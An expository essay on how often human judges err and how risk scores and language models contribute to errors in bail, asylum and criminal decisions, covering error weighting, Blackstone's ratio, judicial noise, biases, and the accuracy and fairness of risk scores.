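# Human error and AI-assisted error in high-stakes legal decisions

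## What counts as a legal error and how errors are compared

Courts decide under uncertainty, and they sometimes convict innocent people, jail people who would have come back for trial, or base rulings on misreadings of the law. They now use two forms of artificial intelligence. Risk scores, which judges receive as advice, are statistical estimates of the chance that a person will miss court or reoffend. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, search case law, summarise files and draft text for judges and their clerks. Both may prevent some human mistakes, but they also introduce new ones. An AI-assisted error is a wrong decision by a person who used an AI system's output in making it. Whether a court should accept such errors in exchange for fewer errors made without AI depends on what counts as an error and how serious each kind is.

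Bail is the best-studied case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge can release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. In some hearings the judge also has the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

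A judge deciding bail can make two kinds of error. If she releases a man who then robs someone, the victim is harmed. If she sets bail that a man cannot pay, and he would have committed no crime, he is harmed. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to compare these harms by asking people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a given crime. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. The questions were hypothetical, but people who had been in jail or had been crime victims gave similar answers. Detention can also lead to a wrongful conviction. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, point out that an innocent person held on a minor charge may plead guilty just to get out.

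### Outcome errors, legal errors and noise

An outcome error is a decision that is wrong on the facts, such as convicting an innocent person or releasing someone who then offends. A legal error is a decision that applies the wrong rule, misreads the record or relies on authority that does not exist, whatever its outcome. Either can occur without the other. A judge may follow the bail statute exactly and release a man who commits a burglary the next week, or the right party may win by relying on a nonexistent case. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu describes how filings by two federal judges in 2025 cited nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to plaintiffs. These were legal errors even if the right parties won. The judges traced them to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Material that a language model invents and someone presents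 as real is called fabricated authority, or often a hallucination.

Noise is unwanted variation in decisions on similar cases, either between judges or within one judge's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences among judges who were assigned cases at random. An observer can detect this kind of noise without knowing the right answer to any single case. Some of the variation comes from disagreement about values, though the defendant's outcome still depends on which judge is assigned. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a strict judge and a lenient one may simply prefer different errors, with the strict judge accepting more needless detentions to avoid releasing people who offend.

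Outcome errors are hard to count in bail cases because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe. Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records does not solve it, because the judge may have detained them for something the records omit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse. The data on released defendants are also imperfect. Studies usually count rearrests or new convictions, but many crimes go unreported, and the number recorded depends partly on how heavily an area is policed. A missed court date is a cleaner measure.

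Ben-Michael and colleagues classify each decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. They acknowledge that this is a simplification: setting cash bail for someone who would pay it and then offend anyway counts as a correct decision, although the bail prevented nothing. Chance also means that even a judge who knew each person's risk exactly would make some outcome errors. Stevenson and Mayson consider detaining people who each have a 20% chance of committing an assault. On average, that policy prevents one assault for every five detentions, so four of the five people lose their liberty needlessly.

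Legal errors are hard to identify because no later event settles whether an opinion read the law correctly. This is partly why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk scores. Fabricated citations are an exception, since anyone can look up whether a case exists.

### Three comparisons

People who claim that AI is "better than judges" often conflate three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate: how well the system predicts what it is supposed to predict, how its predictions compare with those of a judge working alone, and whether a judge who has the system decides better than one who does not.

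High accuracy may mean little by itself. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that always predicts good behaviour is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. A score with predictive power may still do worse than a judge, who can see information the score leaves out. But the judge may also be swayed by a defendant's demeanour or her own fatigue, while the score applies the same inputs in the same way each time. Accuracy measured on past records cannot show which of these differences matters more.

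A score that is more accurate than the judge does not guarantee better decisions, because she may ignore its advice or follow it in the wrong cases. A score that is less accurate overall could still help her if it caught cases she tends to miss and she could tell which ones those were. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison with drug trials, in which early phases establish basic safety, a middle phase compares the drug with a placebo or current practice, and a late phase measures its effect on patients. A court that buys a risk score because it is accurate has only the equivalent of early-phase evidence.

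Ben-Michael and colleagues explain how a randomised trial avoids much of the selective labels problem for the last of the three questions. Suppose a court randomly selects the hearings in which judges see the score, and the two groups of defendants are equally large. Each group should then contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If the judges with the score release 20 more such people, they must also have needlessly restricted about 20 fewer. This comparison doesn't require knowing the total in either group. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, say, the judge told a defendant his score and he changed his behaviour because of it. Because the trial never lets a system decide alone, the same data give only a range of possible values for that case.

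### Weighing one error against the other

Once there are estimates of both errors, the usual way to combine them is an expected loss:

Expected loss = (cost of a wrongful detention × number of wrongful detentions) + (cost of a wrongful release × number of wrongful releases)

Ben-Michael and colleagues use a version of this with proportions instead of counts. They give a wrongful release a weight of 1, so the only number left to choose is how many wrongful releases are as bad as one wrongful detention.

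Consider an invented example with 1,000 defendants. Judges working alone wrongly detain 60 people and wrongly release 100. A system wrongly detains 90 and wrongly releases 40. The system makes 130 errors and the judges make 160, so on a plain count the system wins. The ranking changes with the weight:

| Weight of one wrongful detention | Judges' loss | System's loss | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
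| 1 | 160 | 130 | System |
| 2 | 220 | 220 | Equal |
| 3 | 280 | 310 | Judges |
| 10 | 700 | 940 | Judges |

Compared with the judges, the system wrongly detains 30 more people and wrongly releases 60 fewer. The two therefore do equally well if a wrongful detention counts twice as much as a wrongful release. If it counts for more than that, the judges do better despite making more mistakes. The comparison depends only on these two differences, which a randomised trial can estimate. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore suggest reporting which weights favour each arrangement, given the evidence, and the range in between where the evidence is inconclusive.

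The 90 and the 40 can also change. A risk score produces a probability, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it recommends detention. Raising the cutoff would free some people who would have behaved well and some who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this choice normative, because whoever sets the cutoff takes a position on the relative weight of the two kinds of error, even if they never state it.

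The survey answers that Stevenson and Mayson collected imply that the weight given to detention relative to a crime should depend on the crime. A month in jail has a weight of one against an aggravated assault, but far more than two against a burglary, which the median respondent equated with a single day in jail. The comparison also depends on how likely the crime is. In one study of a widely used risk score, 2.5% of the people in the highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain forty of them for that month to avert one such offence. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime is almost never worthwhile. Their conclusion leaves aside the risk of flight and depends on counting an arrested person's welfare in full. They argue that the presumption of innocence requires this, but concede that the opposite intuition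 is strong in some cases, such as a credible threat against a particular person.

### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal law has long treated some errors as worse than others. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Hardly anyone takes the number ten literally, and *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* treats the maxim as a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions.

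People read the ratio in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a false conviction is ten times worse than a false acquittal, or that ten false acquittals occur for each false conviction. A jury that accepted the first reading should convict only when the chance of guilt is more than ten times the chance of innocence, which means a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that following this rule does not ensure ten false acquittals for each false conviction. The result depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty to begin with. If the evidence in each of 1,000 trials correctly puts the chance of guilt at 95%, juries that apply the rule will convict all 1,000 defendants, producing 50 false convictions and no false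 acquittals.

The expected-loss formula depends on the first reading. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court also used it in *In re Winship* (1970), where he wrote that the standard of proof should reflect the comparative social harm of the two errors. If a court applied a weight of ten to the invented bail example, the judges would have a much lower loss, 700 to 940. Whether a court should apply that weight is less clear, because Blackstone was writing about punishment for a past crime, while bail detention rests on a forecast.

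The weight is also disputed within criminal law. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) traces the prominence of Blackstone's principle to a period when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no compelling justification for it today. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) examined surveys of more than 12,000 people and found that a majority of Americans consider false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, while a sizeable minority think false acquittals are worse. With the two errors weighted equally, the system in the example does better. Such answers call for some caution, since a person may reject Blackstone's ratio because he thinks no error is acceptable. A Texas appeals court raised this possibility about prospective jurors in 2019.

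### What an error count leaves out

Two decision-makers with the same expected loss can still have different error profiles, meaning how often they err, in which direction, against whom, and how easily others notice. In bail cases, a wrongful release is easier to notice because it may lead to a new arrest that becomes widely known, while a wrongful detention produces no visible sign of the error. Fabricated legal authority is easy to check, but it is caught only if someone checks it. One federal judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time told researchers that he or she was unlikely to catch invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel pointed them out.

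Whether errors share a cause also matters. Sixty wrongful detentions by twenty judges probably have many different causes, while ninety by one scoring formula may result from a single flaw that affects every court using the formula. Correlated error is the same mistake repeated across many cases because they share one system. It spreads further than a single judge's bad habit, but engineers who find the flaw can fix it everywhere at once.

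Errors also differ in whether anyone can undo them and whether anyone is accountable for them. In the two federal cases that Wu describes, attorneys alerted the judges, the judges corrected their filings, and it was possible to identify which staff member had used the AI. But nobody can give back a month in jail, and when a judge follows a mistaken score, it is less obvious whose mistake it was. Someone who thinks the number of errors should decide the matter could try to weight errors by these features, but this would be harder for errors that nobody has noticed.

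### How far judges already use AI

The best figures on AI use come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers know of no earlier study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). In December 2025, they emailed 502 of 1,738 US federal judges and received 112 responses (22.3%). More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The tools were chatbots and legal research products, so the survey does not cover risk scores.

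Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only 4.5% (about five judges) said they used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8% (about two) to make them. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, a co-author of the survey, told Wu that he has AI build chronologies of his cases and sometimes draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Using AI this way can introduce a legal error without changing who wins.

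These figures are uncertain. While 38.4% of the judges said they never used any of the listed tools, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using some. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for a question that splits the judges evenly. Response rates ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, of whom only six replied. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, or more wary of admitting what they do, and Jaitley and colleagues cannot tell which effect was larger. They did not survey state judges, who make up most US judges.

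## How human judges err and how often

To know whether AI would reduce a court's errors, we need to know how often the court errs without it. Dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions is a poor way to estimate this, because almost all known exonerations have come from a small group of murder and rape cases, while the convictions include burglary, car theft and tax evasion, where hardly anyone looks for innocent people afterwards. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%, a figure that comes from this calculation. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) call his claim silly in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*.

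Researchers have found better ways to study judges' mistakes, but each one measures something narrower than an overall error rate.

### Wrongful convictions

False convictions are hard to count because a court that knew a defendant was innocent would not have convicted him. Few convictions are later reexamined. About 95% of US felony convictions come from negotiated guilty pleas, at hearings where nobody presents evidence. Most convicted people never have a lawyer again, and appeals seldom concern guilt.

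Death sentences get far more scrutiny than other sentences. Nearly all follow a jury trial, an appeals court reviews every one, and prisoners almost always have lawyers for as long as they stay on death row. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of US prison sentences but about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Gross and colleagues infer that this scrutiny identifies a large share, perhaps most, of the innocent people sentenced to death. If so, exonerations are a rough measure of false convictions in these cases.

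Counting exonerations would still underestimate how many innocent people are sentenced to death. US courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and only 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. Many of the others had arrived on death row recently, and exonerations took ten years on average. Another 35.8% had left death row, mostly for life in prison, where lawyers and courts gave them much less attention. Gross and colleagues estimated that prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who did (95% confidence interval, about one-sixteenth to a little over a quarter).

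They dealt with both problems by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some leave a study early. The method estimates the chance of exoneration in each period among people still on death row, then combines the periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people arrive on death row and courts exonerate 10 of them in the first decade. At the end of that decade, 490 others move to life sentences, leaving 500. Courts exonerate 10 of those in the second decade. A simple count gives 20 exonerations in 1,000, or 2%. Survival analysis gives a 1% chance in the first decade and a 2% chance in the second, or about 3% for someone who stays on death row for both decades.

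From case records, Gross and colleagues estimated that if all defendants sentenced to death in the US remained under that sentence indefinitely, courts would eventually exonerate at least 4.1% of them. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent, since some innocent prisoners never prove it. From 1973 to 2014, US courts sentenced nearly 8,500 people to death and exonerated 138. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Gross said the estimate implies more than 200 other innocent defendants, most of whom were resentenced to life in prison and then "forgotten".

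The estimate treats exoneration as proof of innocence, which may occasionally be wrong. It also assumes that prisoners who left death row were about as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. The true figure is higher than 4.1% if courts tended to spare people whose guilt seemed doubtful, but it could be lower if they mostly spared people who were clearly guilty but had a sympathetic history.

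No comparable figure exists for ordinary convictions, because nobody reviews them closely enough for exonerations to reflect how many of the people convicted are innocent. Scientific American's *Many Prisoners on Death Row are Wrongfully Convicted* quotes the researchers' remark that there were no other reliable estimates of false conviction "in any context". Applying 4.1% to burglary or drug cases would be a guess. Capital murder cases differ from them in the evidence available, the pressure on police to make an arrest and how rarely defendants plead guilty, and these differences do not all change the rate in the same direction. The estimate also leaves out guilty people whom juries acquit, so even for capital cases, the best-measured part of criminal justice, we have only one of the two error rates that an expected-loss comparison needs.

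Known exonerations give some idea of where mistakes begin. *European exonerations*, a study of 144 wrongful convictions, found a false confession in 35.4% of them, a false accusation or perjury in 33.3%, misleading forensic evidence in about a quarter and a flawed eyewitness identification in 23.6%. About a third involved more than one of these. In such cases the court trusted evidence that a suspect, witness, police officer or laboratory had already got wrong, and a more careful judge reading the same file might well have convicted too. But the percentages cover only proven errors, and a false confession that a DNA test later contradicts is easier to expose than a mistaken identification in a case with no physical evidence.

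### Differences between judges

Noise is easier to measure when a court assigns cases to judges at random. If two judges split hundreds of similar cases this way, each should receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a large difference in their decisions must come from the judges.

US immigration courts come close to this. Administrators assign asylum claims so as to even out the workload, without regard to their merits. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied the courts' decisions from January 2000 to August 2004. They compared judges in the same court who had each decided at least fifty claims from people of the same nationality:

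| Court and nationality of applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |

The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese claims. With that many cases each, chance differences in the strength of the claims can't plausibly explain a gap of 72 percentage points.

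Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Chinese asylum applicants won 7% of the time in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, but the two courts may have received different kinds of claim. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the gap, but they can rule it out only when comparing judges in the same building.

Their measure of how many judges are outliers is weaker evidence than the grant rates themselves, because the cutoff depends on the average. They call a judge an outlier if her grant rate is more than 50% above or below her court's average, and by this measure about a third of the judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York were outliers. In Miami, where the average was 23%, a judge who granted 38% of claims counted as one. For Albanians in New York the average was 67%, so even a judge who granted every claim would not have counted.

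Some of the variation is associated with the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Among asylum officers, who consider many claims before they reach court, men granted slightly more than women (44% against 41%), so the gap among judges is not evidence of a general effect of gender. *With Fear, Favor, and Flawed Analysis*, a study of immigration judges' written reasons, also found higher denial rates among male judges and among judges who had worked in immigration enforcement.

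Immigration judges still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (2025) reports a gap of 92.6 percentage points between the highest and lowest grant rates among 63 New York judges. That figure does not control for asylum seekers' nationality, so it may overstate how much of the gap is due to the judges themselves. TRAC, a group that compiles immigration court records, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that the national grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later. These figures do not show whether the courts made more mistakes in 2024 or in 2025.

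#### A court that decides in panels

A single judge decides each case in a US immigration court, but in Switzerland panels of three usually decide asylum appeals, and they do not publish individual votes. In *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig estimated each judge's leanings from 1,739 appeals filed in 2007. A computer program picks the panels according to language, urgency and workload, so each judge sits with many different colleagues. If panels grant more appeals when a particular judge sits on them, and still more when she chairs, a statistical model can estimate how she would decide alone.

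Hangartner and colleagues found few obvious differences between two 2007 cases involving Guinean men without identity papers. In September, a panel rejected one man's appeal. In October, the same three judges, with a different one in the chair, sent the other man's case back for reconsideration, citing the violence in Guinea.

For comparable appeals, the strictest judge would grant an estimated 4.6% if deciding alone, and the most lenient 34.7%. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party preferred to grant 4.8% on average, and those from the Social Democrats 20.3%. The panels reduced these differences but did not remove them. In about 45% of cases, the chair's view seems to have settled the outcome whatever the other two judges thought, though this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 17% to 77%.

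Hangartner and colleagues also estimated how often a different panel would have reached a different result in the same case. The estimate is 8.4% if judges agree on which appeals are stronger and disagree only about how strong an appeal must be to succeed. It is 26.9% if their views of the merits are unrelated after accounting for the applicant's country. The data cannot show which assumption is right. Hangartner and colleagues think the true rate is closer to the lower figure, which seems reasonable because the judges share a legal training and read the same file. But 8.4% may sound more reassuring than it should, because the court rejected about four in five of these appeals, and panels that reject most appeals will usually agree even if they disagree about the close cases.

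### Bias and irrelevant influences

Comparing judges shows how much they differ, but not what influenced their decisions. To find that out, experimenters give judges a written case and change one detail that should not matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments of this kind in which judges or jurors showed anchoring, where an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it, and hindsight bias, where knowing an outcome makes it seem more foreseeable than it was. Hindsight bias matters most in negligence cases, where a court has to decide what a defendant should have foreseen before the accident.

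*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes an anchoring experiment in which legal professionals threw dice before choosing a sentence for a fictional offender. Those who threw a higher number chose longer sentences, even though the dice were obviously irrelevant to the crime.

Anchoring may also occur in real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. The results were consistent with judges anchoring on the wrong number. This evidence is more realistic than a dice game but also more ambiguous, because judges are supposed to consider the guidelines. A judge who follows a miscalculated recommendation has made a legal error, but may simply have trusted a colleague's arithmetic.

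Experiments can show that a bias exists and the direction in which it shifts decisions, but they are much weaker evidence of how many real cases it changes. A judge answering a questionnaire spends minutes on a short file, hears no argument from lawyers and sends nobody to prison. In court she has more time and better information, but also more distractions.

#### Shortcuts

Judges also appear to use less information than they think they do. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges setting bail said they weighed the charges and the defendant's record, job and local ties, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a later experiment on bail, a simple rule that used only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Under such a rule, one factor can settle the decision, however favourable the other information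 is. A follow-up using records from two British courts found the same pattern.

Judges seem to rely on a few factors outside criminal cases too. US federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether one trademark is confusingly similar to another, but two seem to determine the result: how alike the marks are and how close the products are.

A short rule can be surprisingly accurate, so a judge who uses one will not necessarily reach the wrong outcome more often than a judge who uses a long one. But if the law requires her to weigh thirteen factors and she weighs two, she has made a legal error even when the right side wins. Her written opinion may still discuss all thirteen, which would make the error hard to see.

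#### Breaks and the order of cases

The best-known evidence of an irrelevant influence on judges comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, recorded when judges took their two daily food breaks, which divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell gradually from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero, then jumped back to about 65% after the break. The data covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days, from two boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests (quoted in Good Authority's *Jerome Frank vindicated*).

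The near-zero figure is less reliable than the starting one. Sessions varied in length, so the last points on the graph are based on few cases. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* also notes that on most days the rate did not quite reach zero.

A more serious objection, raised by critics in the same journal, is that the boards did not hear cases in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, usually came last in a session, so the decline could reflect weaker cases instead of tired or hungry judges. The critics had collected their own data on hearings from June 2011, but it did not include the order of cases, so they could not test this explanation directly. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Later research on early-release decisions found a similar but weaker pattern.

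The fall from 65% to zero is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of a missed meal. Time since the last break may well have some effect, but separating it from the effect of case order would require hearing cases in random order. Even a perfect experiment would not show which decisions were wrong, since a tired judge might deny parole to a prisoner who deserved it, or a rested judge might release someone who should have stayed in prison.

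A judge's recent decisions may also affect the next one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum judges whose successive decisions tended to alternate more than chance would predict. This would fit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result, the other is due. A judge who has granted several claims in a row may start to suspect the next applicant for reasons unrelated to that applicant.

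*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes a broader test that doesn't require naming the irrelevant influence in advance. If a model can predict a judge's decision before she hears the case, the hearing may have little effect on her decision. The article applies this test to about half a million US asylum decisions by 441 judges. Predictability alone is weak evidence that a judge is indifferent to what she hears, since an applicant's nationality is known before the hearing and is relevant to the danger he would face at home. A prediction based mainly on the judge's identity would be more worrying.

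### Error or disagreement

Two judges can read the evidence correctly, understand the law and still disagree, because they may differ over which mistake is worse, as strict and lenient judges do in bail cases. In asylum cases, a wrongful denial may return someone to persecution, while a wrongful grant protects someone who does not qualify. A judge who worries more about wrongful denials will accept weaker evidence than a colleague who worries more about wrongful grants.

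Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly in a court whose average is too low because other judges decide unfairly. Treating the average as the correct rate would assume that the majority is right.

The Swiss results are consistent with judges applying different thresholds, since the judges' preferences matched how their parties voted on asylum in parliament. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite evidence that ideology can distort how judges assess facts and how broadly they read precedents. A judge who disbelieves a witness because she dislikes where his testimony leads is making an error, whatever threshold she favours. Researchers cannot use grant rates to tell this kind of error from a stricter threshold, because both produce the same number of denials.

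*With Fear, Favor, and Flawed Analysis* reports patterns of incompetence and bias in immigration decisions, which anyone would count as errors. It also reports that when judges believed an applicant but still refused protection, the most common reason was that the applicant did not meet one of two demanding parts of the legal definition of a refugee. The article criticises those requirements as arguably too restrictive and inconsistent with international norms. That looks more like a dispute about what the law should be than a mistake by judges who applied it as it stood.

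If each case has a single right answer, the rate of disagreement between judges gives a minimum error rate, even without knowing who is right. If two panels decide the same 100 appeals and disagree about 10, at least one panel must be wrong in each of those 10, so at least 10 of the 200 decisions, or 5%, are errors. The minimum error rate is half the rate of disagreement. For the Swiss court, it is about 4% on the lower estimate and 13% on the higher one.

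There is no corresponding maximum, because two panels can agree and both be wrong. A court that denied every claim would have no noise, but it would wrongly reject every genuine refugee. Any human or automated system that makes decisions more uniform could similarly reduce noise without making them more accurate. And if reasonable judges could properly decide some cases either way, even the minimum is too high.

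### What long experience is worth

Researchers only partly know how human judges err and how often. They can say which way an arbitrary number or knowledge of the outcome tends to push a judge, and they can measure how much the decisions of two judges in the same courthouse differ. But they cannot say what share of a court's decisions are wrong, except for one kind of error in one small and unusual group of cases.

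A defender of human judges might reply that courts don't need an exact count of errors, because they have spent centuries learning how judges go wrong and building procedures to account for it. Some evidence supports this. A Swiss judge who would grant a third of appeals on her own often needs two colleagues to agree, which keeps her from granting that many. Some US asylum offices, where officers decide cases before they reach court, were much more consistent than others, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think training and supervision could explain the difference. They recommended more training and stronger appeals, and rejected quotas for grants. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration scholar who responded to their findings, warned against drastic remedies and thought some inconsistency should be accepted.

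This is a good reason not to discard a familiar procedure merely because nobody has measured its error rate, but a weaker reason to assume that the rate is low. In 1923 Learned Hand, one of the most admired American judges, dismissed the idea of an innocent man being convicted as a "ghost" and "an unreal dream". He had years of experience on the bench, but judges rarely learn that someone they convicted was innocent unless a lawyer or investigator keeps working on the case. When prisoners were moved off death row, their chance of exoneration fell by about seven-eighths, even though the move had no bearing on whether they were guilty.

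## How AI systems err on legal tasks, compared with judges

Researchers can test an AI system in ways they cannot test a judge, such as giving it the same case a thousand times or changing one word to see whether the answer changes. But to identify errors, they still need to know the right answer, which is as hard to establish for a system's decisions as for a judge's. Tests of a system alone also do not show how a judge would decide with its help.

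### From criminal record to risk label

A risk score starts from a few facts that courts already have on file, such as a defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. Its designers use records of people released in the past to estimate how strongly each fact was associated with a missed court date or a new arrest. They turn these estimates into weights, which add up to a probability for a new defendant, say 35%. Someone then sets a threshold that turns the probability into a label such as "high risk".

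Most of these tools are simpler than the term AI suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that they mostly use old statistical methods instead of machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment adds up nine weighted factors, and its designers appear to have rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The company behind COMPAS, a well-known commercial score, publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is also roughly a weighted sum. The only advanced machine-learning system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

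Errors can enter at every step, starting with the choice of what to predict. A court wants to know about future crime, but the records contain arrests. A man in a heavily policed neighbourhood will build up a longer record than someone elsewhere who commits the same offences, so a risk score will rate him as riskier. He may in fact be more likely to be arrested again. Checking the score against later arrests cannot reveal the problem, because the same policing affects both his record and his later arrests.

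A risk score can also be wrong because it omits a relevant input. One that ignores gender can overestimate the risk that women will reoffend, because it treats them like men with the same record. Rounding the weights loses a little more information, since 1.6 and 2.4 both become 2. Applying a threshold loses much more, because with a cutoff of 35%, defendants at 36% and 90% get the same label, while those at 34% and 36% get different ones.

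Researchers often measure a risk score's accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. If we pick one person who was later rearrested and one who was not, the AUC is the chance that the score ranked the first as riskier. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so the tools ranked roughly three in ten pairs the wrong way round. AUCs for scores used in sentencing ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people the range was 0.57 to 0.75, which suggests that small samples produced some of the extreme results.

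The AUC measures only whether a score puts people in the right order. A score could rank everyone perfectly and still be twice each person's true risk, so a judge would read 40% when the right figure was 20%. Researchers detect this error by checking calibration, which means checking whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration.

### Unequal errors between groups

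A well-calibrated score can still make different errors for different groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people a score labels high risk are later rearrested, and a tenth of those it labels low risk. This holds in both of two groups of 1,000 people, but group A contains more people with long records:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 500 people, 250 rearrested | 200 people, 100 rearrested |
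| Low-risk label | 500 people, 50 rearrested | 800 people, 80 rearrested |
| Share of people not rearrested who had a high-risk label | 250 of 700 (36%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |
| Share of people rearrested who had a low-risk label | 50 of 300 (17%) | 80 of 180 (44%) |

The "high risk" label means the same probability of rearrest in both groups, but people in group A who would not be rearrested are three times as likely to receive it as such people in group B. A court could equalize these rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then "high risk" would mean a different probability in each group. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates, only a score that never made a mistake could satisfy both standards of fairness. A judge who estimated every defendant's risk accurately would face the same problem, but it would be harder to see because judges don't write down probabilities.

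Removing race from the inputs does not solve this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that risk tools already omit race but usually include age, and that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. If heavier policing partly explains why group A has more arrests, its members are worse off still, because the score overstates how much crime they commit compared with group B.

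### Would a score decide bail better than judges?

Any comparison of a risk score with judges faces the selective labels problem, which is that outcomes are missing for the people judges jailed. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem by using differences in release rates among New York City judges.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court, so jailing ten more people prevented about three missed court dates. An algorithm then chooses ten people to jail from the 90 the lenient judge released. Researchers know which of the 90 missed court, so they can check the algorithm's choices. If six of the ten missed court, jailing them would leave 80 people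 free with nine missed dates, compared with 12 for the strict judge, who also released 80.

This comparison works only for policies that jail people whom a lenient judge released. If a policy frees people whom every judge would jail, there are no recorded outcomes for those people, so researchers have to estimate their outcomes from those of released people with similar records.

In simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues found that following their algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The figures assume that the algorithm would have made every decision, and no court released anyone on its advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the algorithm builds many decision trees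 in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, whereas courts mostly use simple point scales. The gains are therefore not evidence for the Public Safety Assessment. In Dane County, its recommendations would have been harsher than the judges' decisions if followed on their own.

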